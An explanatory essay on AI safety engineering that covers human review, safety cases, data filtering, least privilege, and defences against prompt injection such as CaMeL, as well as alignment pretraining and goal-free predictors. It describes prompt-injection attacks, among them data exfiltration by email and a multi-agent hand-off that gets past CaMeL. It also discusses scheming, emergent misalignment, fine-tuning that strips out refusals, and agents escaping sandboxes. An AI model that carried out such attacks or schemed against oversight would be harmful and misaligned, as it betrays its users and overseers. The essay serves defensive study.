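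AI can also help people check documents. A court may issue a default judgment when a defendant does not respond to a claim, but someone still has to check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers with an AI assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without one and took 24% to 34% less time. It probably helped that the assistant supplied citations and the requirements were definite, because a person can look up a cited passage much faster than they can judge a whole argument.

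### How many errors does a reviewer see?

Reviewers cannot catch errors in decisions they never look at. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, and one person checks 200 at random:

Wrong decisions: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100

Share checked: 200 ÷ 10,000 = 2%

Wrong decisions seen: 100 × 0.02 = 2

The other 98 errors go through unseen, however careful the reviewer is. On about one day in seven, the sample will contain no errors. The reviewer also has less than two and a half minutes for each decision in an eight-hour day.

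A reviewer can look at a wrong decision without recognizing the error. If this reviewer performed like the experts in the *EduPanel* study, they would catch 44% of the two errors, or about 0.9 a day. They would also object to 10% of the 198 correct decisions, or about 20. If their word were final, they would overturn more than twenty correct decisions for every wrong one they fixed. The rates would differ in another task, but when errors are rare, false objections easily outnumber correct ones.

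Random checks are still a good way to measure how often the system goes wrong. After thirty days, the reviewer would have prevented very little harm, but they would have seen 6,000 decisions and about 60 errors, enough for a reasonable estimate of the 1% error rate if they recognised all the errors.

The company could prevent more harm by directing the reviewer to suspicious cases. Suppose a second program flags 200 decisions a day, including 80 of the 100 wrong ones. If the reviewer corrects 80% of those 80 errors, they fix 64 a day instead of at most two. But the program misses the other 20 wrong decisions, and a reviewer who looks only at flagged cases will never see them.

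A simulation of SNAP, the US food assistance programme, suggests keeping some ordinary review for this reason. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), the simulated AI could not detect certain types of error. When it flagged 60% of the other errors, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions down to the target error rate, and adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that number to 25. When it flagged all of the other errors, the numbers were 21 and 27. These results depend on assumed rates.

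### Oversight as a premise in a safety case

Developers also rely on supervision when they argue that an AI model is safe. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a scheming model would need to be somewhat aware of its own situation and as stealthy as the most skilled humans. Its tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the necessary abilities.

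The stealth requirement depends on human oversight. DeepMind argues that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under comparable oversight would need similar skill to do so. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) challenged this premise in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Their six-person team spent about four person-months on the review and had only limited contact with DeepMind.

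The reviewers objected that DeepMind had not specified what the oversight would consist of. The safety case covered "internal deployment" but did not explain which teams would use the model, what they would use it for, or who would check its work. The reviewers also doubted the comparison with employees. AI systems work faster and on a larger scale, many copies can make the same mistake, and they may produce more output than people can check. The people checking it are subject to automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure.

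The reviewers also gave examples of severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both were accidents, so they do not show that a saboteur could easily escape notice. Knight's loss also falls short of the $1 billion threshold the reviewers used for severe harm.

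The objection about unspecified oversight is stronger because it does not depend on these examples. Nobody can judge whether "comparable oversight" would catch a scheming model without knowing how many people will check what share of its work. Barrett and colleagues commended DeepMind for publishing the case but could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or meant it only as research. They attributed the case's gaps to the state of the field.

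Newer systems may be harder to review. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that, in the UK AI Security Institute's testing, the most capable AI models are becoming harder to monitor.

### What people add

The case for keeping a supervisor is that people can handle situations the designers missed. One of Uber's test operators did so before the Tempe crash, when an oncoming vehicle entered the lane of a test vehicle that was driving itself. The operator took control and steered away, avoiding the oncoming vehicle but hitting a parked car. Nobody knows what the automated system would have done.

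Successful rescues are easy to undercount. This one appears in the NTSB's report, which lists crashes and other incidents, because the vehicle hit something. If the operator had avoided hitting anything, the rescue would not have been listed. Accident reports therefore make supervision look worse than it is, although we cannot tell from them by how much.

People also notice different kinds of errors than machines do. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a team of AI agents and a person ran three experiments. The person detected only 12% of the agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third, but spotting these errors often required scientific judgement. For example, the person noticed that the agents had fitted a crystal's orientation to data with no valid peaks. The agents mostly found problems by reading code and logs, while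 the person looked at the images and considered whether they made physical sense. The percentages cover only errors that were eventually found, so the team may have missed others.

Bainbridge likewise thought people could be impressive problem solvers when not under time pressure. The physicist looking at a plot and the driver watching for a pedestrian are both supervisors, but the driver has no time to stop and think.

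### What a supervisor needs

Supervisors first need enough time, which designers can provide by slowing the process down or making it safe to pause. In an office, managers have to provide that time. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends a minimum review budget for safety-critical decisions, so that checks do not gradually become cursory as the workload grows.

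Supervisors also need to know what the system is doing. Automatic controls can hide a fault by correcting for it until it is too large to correct, so Bainbridge wanted them to fail obviously. She added that if a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. For AI output, Kasneci and Kasneci recommend giving reviewers the primary evidence as well as the AI's conclusion.

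A reviewer who spots an error also needs the authority to stop or reverse the decision. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person signs off on decisions but cannot, in practice, judge them independently. Formal authority is not enough if the person does not know how to use it. Pilots of the 737 MAX could switch off the automatic system involved in its crashes, but Shneiderman points out that Boeing had not trained them to do so.

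Finally, supervisors need practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. Simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least experience of faults. The cost of this training reduces the savings from automation.

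An organisation can test its reviewers by planting known errors in the work they review and counting how many they catch. Without such a test, when reviewers approve nearly everything, managers cannot tell whether the AI is very good or the reviewers have stopped checking. The planted errors should be rare, because Bainbridge warned that making a system fail more often causes operators to stop trusting it. At two planted errors a day, a reviewer would take ten working weeks to review a hundred.

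## Can hazards be removed from an AI system instead of guarded against?

Developers can remove some hazards from an AI system, for example by leaving dangerous facts out of a model's training data or by building an assistant that cannot send email. Nobody then has to watch for the harms that depended on those facts or that ability. But the same knowledge and abilities often make the system useful, and a later user can restore many of them by pasting in a document or connecting a new tool.

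### Varshney's proposal

In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, applied four general safety strategies to machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program works out its own rules from examples. Varshney was mainly concerned with distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine. A model trained there may learn to recognise the machine instead of the disease, and will then fail at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone.

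| Strategy | Everyday example | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship filled with a gas other than hydrogen | Use models that people can read, and leave out inputs that do not cause the outcome |
| Safety reserves | A cable that can bear several times its load | Train for the worst plausible conditions, not the average |
| Safe failure | An electrical fuse | Let the model decline to answer and pass the case to a person |
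| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training and warning signs | Design software that guides its users, and publish code and data for inspection |

Varshney expressed safety reserves mathematically. For each set of conditions a model might operate under, a developer compares its expected error with the lowest that any model could achieve there, then picks the model whose largest shortfall is smallest. Suppose the best achievable error rates at two hospitals are 2% and 6%. Model A gets 2% of cases wrong at the first hospital and 20% at the second, while model B gets 5% and 8% wrong. A falls short by up to 14 percentage points and B by at most 3, so the developer would choose B, even if most patients attend the first hospital, where A does better.

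A model designed to fail safely usually gives no answer when a case lies close to the boundary between two categories, such as "healthy" and "ill". But a very unusual case may lie far from the boundary, so the model's confidence seems high even though its training data included nothing similar. Varshney advised always sending rare combinations of features to a person.

Only part of the "inherently safe" row removes a hazard. Removing a misleading input does, because the model cannot rely directly on an input it never receives. A readable model only gives a person the chance to notice a bad rule, which is closer to inspection. A longer version of the argument, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), excludes explanations produced afterwards for a complex model from inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning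 Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied Varshney's four strategies to self-driving cars, but judged inherently safe AI to be far off and concentrated on safe failure and safety margins.

In 2026 Kroll and colleagues complained that AI researchers and developers still give too little attention to designing hazards out. The usual approaches they list all leave the hazard in place: training a model to behave better, probing it for known failures, adding filters, and leaving users to monitor the results.

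Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make a similar criticism of safety cases for advanced AI. Developers tend to argue that a model is safe because tests before release found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers run tests too, but they also rely on decisions made throughout the design to reduce the chance of harm. An AI developer could, for example, change a model's training so that it knows less about chemical and biological weapons.

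### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A language model learns facts from the text it trains on. Developers commonly train it afterwards to refuse dangerous requests, but the model still contains the facts. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Further training, known as fine-tuning, can undo the refusals, and most protections added after the main training fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

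O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether leaving hazardous facts out of a model's training text would keep the model ignorant of them. They trained several models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text with material related to biological weapons removed.

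The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a technical word list, and about 92% of documents contained too few to need another look. A small language model could then read the rest and decide which to remove, using less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and dropped every document the word search caught, including a good deal of harmless biology.

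O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a fairly harmless multiple-choice biology test used as a proxy for knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. On the original test, a model could score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers, while random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others.

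On the version of the test with separate answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they showed less dangerous knowledge than the unfiltered model but slightly more than models protected by circuit breaking, a technique that trains a finished model to scramble its processing of dangerous material. Filtering did not appear to harm general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

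Removing hazardous knowledge held up better under fine-tuning than guarding it did. The researchers trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had left out. The models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with earlier protections had. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had nothing to do with biological weapons, quickly disabled circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of such weapons. Circuit breaking had guarded knowledge that was still in the model, whereas the filtered models had little to recover.

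A model can still use facts that were filtered out of its training data if somebody supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well because they could find the answers in the abstracts. Circuit breaking helped against this, and combining it with filtering gave better protection against several attacks. However, no combination of defenses tested could withstand fine-tuning and supplied text together.

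Filtering therefore removes a body of facts from the model but leaves its ability to read and reason. A later user can restore the facts by fine-tuning the model on suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting such text could be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They also admit that 10,000 steps is not much training, and that someone who can run a hundred steps can easily run thousands. Connecting the model to a search tool is much easier still. They point out that a person with the same tool could look up the information directly, so the model would add little. That argument is reasonable for a single fact, but less so for a task that involves combining many sources.

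Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and sometimes ended up with models that were easier to push into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise information to answer a technical question but can be rude or compliant without it. Their own models were small and weak by current standards, so the experiment cannot show whether a much more capable model would work out the missing facts from the ordinary biology it still knew.

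### An email assistant with three powers

Developers can also limit what a system is able to do. Under the principle of least privilege, long established in computer security, each program gets only the permissions its task requires. A program that displays a calendar, for example, does not need access to a bank account.

The principle is especially important for AI agents because of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent will read. A language model receives its user's request and any other text as one stream, and cannot reliably identify which instructions to follow. For example, if an assistant reads incoming email, a stranger can give it instructions by sending a message.

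Consider an assistant that reads messages from outside, sees private files and can send mail. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an agent with this combination of powers can easily be tricked into stealing its user's data. Simon Willison, a software developer, also coined the term "prompt injection". Removing any one of the powers breaks the chain, but each removal leaves other harms:

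| Power removed | Harm that disappears | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reading outside messages | A stranger can no longer instruct the assistant by email | The assistant may misunderstand its user and send a private file to the wrong person |
| Seeing private files | The assistant cannot leak those files | A stranger can make it send mail in the user's name, or leak other messages in the inbox |
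| Sending mail | The assistant cannot email anything to anyone | A stranger can distort its summaries, or tamper with a draft that the user then sends |

An email assistant without access to private files can still read the private information in its user's inbox. In one of Willison's examples, an attacker emails the assistant a request to forward its user's password-reset messages. Even an assistant that could see nothing private might do harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker using such an assistant to ask the victim's co-worker to approve a security-sensitive action.

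For most people, the best power to remove from an email assistant is the power to send. An assistant that cannot read incoming mail is of little use, but the user can easily press "send" instead. *Agentic Email* describes someone who gives an agent read-only access to email and no internet connection. The agent writes its drafts to a plain text file, where formatting cannot hide instructions. This setup removes the agent's power to send but still relies on a procedural safeguard, because the user has to read each draft properly.

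Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses a similar email assistant to introduce the general rule that, until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the three powers in any one session. The rule's stated aim is to avoid the most serious consequences of an attack. An assistant that reads outside messages and sends mail can still impersonate its user, so a diagram in Conffab's 2025 repost of the article overstates the rule's protection by labelling every pair of powers "safe".

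Users can easily undo these removals. Willison points out that the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to AI systems, encourages people to mix tools from different sources. Almost any tool that contacts a website can send data out, even if it only loads an image. A user who adds a web browser to an assistant that cannot send email gives it a new way to leak files, and the company that built the assistant may never know.

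Some systems need very few powers. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, give the example of an internal reporting tool that trained staff use and that cannot alter data. They think good basic design, including limits on access, is usually enough for such low-stakes tools. For more complex or valuable systems, they recommend adding staff training, automatic fault detection and monitoring after release.

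### Separating instructions from data

An assistant that must keep all three powers can still have a design that stops outside text from choosing its actions. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to a manager:

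1. A "privileged" model reads the request, but none of the user's calendar or mail. It writes a short program that fetches the schedule, has it formatted and emails it to the manager.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When the program needs a model to read outside text, it calls a separate "quarantined" model that has no access to tools.
3. The software labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it.
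4. Before using any tool, the software checks those labels against a security policy and blocks the action if the policy forbids it.

A malicious calendar entry cannot add a step to this program, because the model that reads the entry cannot choose actions. The entry can still change what the email says, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out for designs of this type. If the assistant is replying to an attacker, the attacker's message might cause the assistant to hide private information in the reply using invisible characters.

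A stricter policy can prevent outside text from affecting an email's subject or body. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formalizes an email tool that sends a message only if both come entirely from trusted sources. But this policy also prevents the assistant from emailing a colleague a summary of a customer's complaint, which is the sort of job people want it to do.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured how well CaMeL works when several agents share a task. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models, with and without CaMeL protecting each agent. They switched off the optional security policies, so the results show only the effect of separating instructions from data.

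| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On average, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune. The attacks were a fixed set, and attackers who adapt their methods have beaten every leading model tested in a large trial. Zero success rates with CaMeL deserve more confidence because its structure explains them. Even if a cleverly worded message persuades a model that has no tools, it cannot give the model any.

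The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all exploited the hand-off between agents. In a separate demonstration, the researchers asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie. One agent fetched the data from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator did not obey the instruction, but it included the text in its request to a third agent, which handled messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and sent the data to both Julie and the outside address.

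The system as a whole had broken its rules even though each agent had followed its own. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that this is a general weakness. If agents can freely pass results to one another and at least one tool returns untrusted text, some user request will carry that text into another agent's instructions. They solve this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels and having the software enforce the separation. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded.

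The protection makes agents less useful. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write its program before seeing what the tools will return. For the two strongest models the loss was 13.4 points, so it may shrink as models improve. Separating the channels between agents lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average.

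*SecureClaw* (2026) found a larger loss of usefulness. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while Progent, which restricts an agent's permissions, let 24 attacks through and completed 59 tasks. The paper promotes a rival system, and both programs had to be adapted to its test, so the exact figures may understate CaMeL's performance. The direction of the trade-off is still plausible, because an agent that cannot change its plan after reading something new will fail at tasks that require it to.

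*INFUSE* (2026) reports a much worse security result for controls in the style of CaMeL and Progent, adapted for agents that work through a command line. Neither control produced a measurable drop in successful attacks overall, though the paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. One possible reason is that a command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, so controlling access tool by tool achieves little. Developers cannot assume that a system based on CaMeL's general idea will provide the same protection.

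If built properly, the design eliminates one hazard, which is that outside text could add actions to a single agent's plan. The security policies only guard against the misuse of data within that plan, and someone has to write them well. A later developer can reintroduce the original hazard by connecting a second agent and passing it text in the ordinary way.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an environment that restricts a program's access to the rest of the computer or network. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe two common kinds. One blocks an agent from reading files outside its project, such as a folder of passwords, and the other stops it from contacting unapproved websites.

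Sandboxes are barriers, like the containment around a reactor. They leave the agent as capable as before and protect only as long as they have no gaps. AI developers disclosed in 2026 that agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems. Even an intact sandbox can allow harm through a permitted channel. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox lets an agent send email, an attacker can still get it to send sensitive data in a plausible message.

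Developers can sandbox an agent and also remove hazards from the sandbox. An agent that reviews code from strangers has to read untrusted text, so the UT Austin slides suggest running it without secrets or without network access. If the sandbox contains no password, the agent cannot leak one from there, even if other safeguards fail.

Removing a power from software is less final than removing chlorine from a plant. After a developer takes away an assistant's permission to use a mail server, the server still exists, and an assistant that escapes and finds a password can regain access. The removal therefore depends partly on how well other people secure their systems. That dependence matters more as AI agents get better at breaking into computers.

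### A simple controller that can take over

When a learned system has to control something dangerous, engineers can add a simpler controller to override it. The learned system normally makes the decisions, while a separate monitor checks whether the machine is within safe limits. If the machine is about to leave those limits, the simple controller takes over. Control engineers call this a Simplex architecture. They can verify the simple controller thoroughly, which they could not do for a large learned model.

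Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe the requirement using automatic emergency braking. They call the set of known safe states S and the braking action EB, and require that:

EB(S) ⊆ S

In words, if the car starts braking in any safe state, it must end up in a safe state too.

Suppose a learned system drives a warehouse vehicle at up to 4 metres per second. Its brakes take 0.25 seconds to respond, then slow it by 2 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is:

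(4 × 0.25) + 4² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1 + 4 = 5 metres

If the monitor checks ten times a second, the vehicle can travel another 0.4 metres between checks. The simple controller should therefore brake whenever an obstacle is within 5.4 metres. This works for stationary obstacles, however badly the learned system drives.

The guarantee depends on the brakes, the floor and the sensors. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the vehicle would need 9 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle at more than 2.5 metres per second. Someone could also step out too close in front of the vehicle for it to stop in time. If the monitor relies on a learned vision system to spot obstacles, safety again depends on a learned component. The vehicle could fail to brake because the vision system missed a person, even if engineers had fully verified the braking controller.

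This arrangement removes the need to trust the learned system's driving decisions, but the moving vehicle is still a hazard. The backup is active protection, and a later user can switch it off, as Uber did with the Volvo's own emergency braking.

Gearing that limited the vehicle to 1 metre per second would reduce the hazard itself. The vehicle would have one-sixteenth of the energy and could stop in half a metre on a dry floor or three-quarters of a metre on a wet one. It would also take four times as long to cross the warehouse, and a manager who wanted faster deliveries would have to replace the gears instead of changing a setting.

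The same choice arises for an agent that pays invoices. A simple program could block any payment that would take the day's total above £500. This works because the limit is easy to state and check, whereas nobody could write a rule that short for deciding whether an agent's advice is misleading. But the agent could still empty the company's account if the program failed or someone raised the limit. Following Kletz's advice to keep less of the hazardous material, the company could instead give the agent a separate account with £500 in it and no overdraft. The company could then lose at most £500, until somebody topped up the account.

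## Can an AI model carry a guarantee of safety into every use?

No known method gives an AI model a guarantee of safety that holds in every use. A company can limit the losses from an invoice-paying agent by giving it an account with only £500 in it, but this protects only that company. A developer who supplies one model to thousands of companies would prefer safety that holds wherever the model is used. Researchers have looked for this in the model's trained character, in a design without goals, in mathematical proof and in testing before release. Each approach can support a claim about safety, but only under conditions that the model cannot ensure by itself.

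### Raising a model with good values

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model acquires most of its knowledge and skills by learning to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers teach it to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) compare leaving values until the second stage to "putting lipstick on a pig". They want developers to build values in from the first token of pretraining.

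Aydin and colleagues propose "model raising", in which existing models would rewrite the pretraining text as the experiences of a single "I". The new model would see a narrator say that they are reading *Moby Dick* today, rather than the bare text of the novel. A lesson on forestry might come from a kind grandfather who also talks about stewardship. The material would run from simple to difficult, so definitions of honesty would come long before ethical dilemmas in medicine or law. Aydin and colleagues expect values and skills to become so entangled that it would be hard to remove the values and keep the skills.

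Aydin and colleagues compare AI to nuclear power. Early reactor designers concentrated on getting energy out of fission, then added safety devices to control the weaknesses of their reactors. Those devices could fail, as at Chernobyl in 1986, and engineers turned to reactors that were safe by design. Aydin and colleagues want AI developers to make the same change before an AI disaster happens.

The analogy is weakest on whether safety carries over to later users, which is what matters most to them. The metal in EBR-II's core expanded when it got hot, whoever was running the reactor. A model's values, however, are stored in the same adjustable numbers as everything else it has learned, so fine-tuning can change them. A closer comparison would be a reactor whose customers could each replace the fuel. A model that can write malicious software but tends not to is also not inherently safe in the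 IAEA's sense, because good values don't remove the hazardous ability.

Aydin and colleagues report no experiments. They also accept that early values might not be enough on their own, but could serve as one more layer of protection.

### What later training does to early values

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version of the idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only what the text said about AI. For one model, they added invented articles, stories and research papers in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved well. These made up about 1% of the text.

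The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned (contrary to what the model's developers intended). In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training. The added documents covered only the first set of scenarios.

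| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The benefit persisted after post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The benefit also persisted after fine-tuning on another 728 million tokens of Python programming and multiple-choice questions. These results are good evidence for part of what Aydin and colleagues expect, because they show that pretraining can create tendencies that ordinary later training does not erase.

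When Tice and colleagues instead fine-tuned the models on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, every model began to behave badly on unrelated subjects too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The good examples gave no consistent protection. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the model trained on the good examples recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

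So early values can survive later training, as long as the later training is benign. A model's original developer can enforce that condition only while it controls who fine-tunes the model and on what. A company could break it without meaning harm, for example by fine-tuning a medical assistant on records full of bad advice.

The experiments also cast doubt on the need to include good examples from the start of training. When Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1% of training before post-training, the finished model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples were included throughout. Strangely, the model given examples of misbehaving AI behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text.

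In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and introduced safety material, such as refusals and explanations of why something is harmful, at different points in pretraining. When the models generated text in the usual way, they were safest before any fine-tuning if this material was introduced 20% or 60% of the way through. Starting early worked best when the models instead used a procedure that drops possible continuations the model itself marks as likely to be harmful. The best time to introduce safety material therefore depended on how someone would later run the model.

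Supporters of model raising can reply that nobody has tested the full proposal. Adding 1% of good examples is much less ambitious than rewriting everything in the first person, and the models tested were far smaller than current commercial ones. Other work suggests that stronger methods can help. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) uses the term "native safety" for safety a model acquires in pretraining and keeps through fine-tuning, and cites studies in which such models kept their safety substantially better than models made safe only in post-training.

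In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) offer one such method. They insert a short verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe", after every passage of the pretraining text, so that the model learns to check its own output and stop when that output becomes unsafe. They tested the method in a small artificial world of drugs and their effects. The training data might include the fact that drug B leads to heart failure, but the researchers left out answers to the reverse question of which drug causes it. The model worked out many of these answers anyway. After harmless fine-tuning, attacks got it to reveal them 43% of the time. Adding the verdicts to the same data cut this to 2%.

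That is a large improvement, but Li and colleagues assume that attackers can reach the model only through a company's online service. Someone with their own copy could change the model or ignore its signal to stop.

Careful fine-tuning can also prevent much of the damage. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models fine-tuned on insecure code became misaligned after 40 steps, but stopping at step 8 preserved their new skill and their good behaviour. Stopping early is a useful precaution for a company adapting a model, but it is a procedural safeguard, since it works only if whoever does the fine-tuning knows when to stop.

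### A predictor with no goals

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the problem of character by designing an AI with no goals of its own. They suspect that unwanted goals arise when a model imitates people and when developers reward it for the effects of its answers. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would only estimate how likely a statement y is in a context x, written Q(y | x).

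The predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, which is what a set of starting beliefs becomes after taking account of the evidence. With starting beliefs P₀ and a dataset Dₙ of n observations, the target is:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Two features of the training are meant to keep the predictor from acquiring goals. First, the dataset records most text as something a person said, not as a fact. An entry might read "the Flat Earth Society stated this in 2025", and the predictor has to explain why someone would say it. A threat or a plan in the text then becomes evidence about its writer instead of behaviour to copy. Second, training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers, which is what Bengio and colleagues mean by "disinterested". The predictor may learn that a forecast would cause a panic, but it gets no reward for causing or preventing one.

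Before the system releases each answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the chance of a specified harm, H, compared with saying nothing. If the increase reaches a set level, the system withholds the answer.

Many small increases could add up, so there is also a measure of excess harm for the system as a whole. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

a(Q) = logit Pₙ(H | guarded answers) − logit Pₙ(H | no answers)

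A negative result counts as zero. The logit of a probability p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. A predictor is dangerous if a(Q) exceeds a safety threshold, A_safe, which people have to choose.

Suppose designers choose a threshold of 1. If the harm has a 0.1% chance of happening without the system, the threshold allows the system to raise that chance to about 0.27%. If the chance is already 10%, the same threshold allows it to rise to about 23%. Designers would therefore need a much stricter threshold for a serious harm that is already fairly likely.

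The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Bengio and colleagues define the two terms by sorting all possible predictors into bands according to their distance from the target, as measured by the training objective. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C_bad is a limit on how many times training can multiply that share. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof is that the product of the two terms limits the probability within every band, so it also limits the average across bands.

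The theorem assumes that a finite C_bad exists and that training cannot reach predictors that were impossible at the start. Its result is reassuring only if C_bad × R_shell is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that it is, but do not prove it. They expect C_bad to be modest because training contains no signal that points towards harmful predictors. That is true only if the training process ignores the consequences of deployment and nobody has selected the starting beliefs or data to steer events.

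They expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail has to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users before a mental-health chatbot does severe harm. If 1% of predictors made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be:

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio and colleagues say that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure is so small because it treats the errors as independent. A predictor with one mistaken idea about how vulnerable people deteriorate could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. The safeguards at Bhopal did not fail independently either. Nobody can directly calculate R_shell or C_bad in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in a band would disprove a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none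 would not prove it.

The proposal is best defended without C_bad. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the posterior, so if the guarded system would be safe using the posterior, it should become safe as the predictor gets closer to it. Removing any reward for influencing the world is also a sensible precaution, even if nobody can quantify the benefit.

Both arguments guarantee safety only relative to the posterior, which can be wrong about the world. A perfectly honest predictor trained on the chemistry of the 1930s would probably have predicted that CFCs were safe, because there was no evidence yet that they damage the ozone layer. The guarantee also covers only a single predictor, not interactions between several predictors, misuse of honest answers, or AI agents that other developers build on top of the predictor.

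The guarantee also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues say that situations where silence is itself risky need a separate analysis. The fail-safe valves at Fukushima had a similar weakness.

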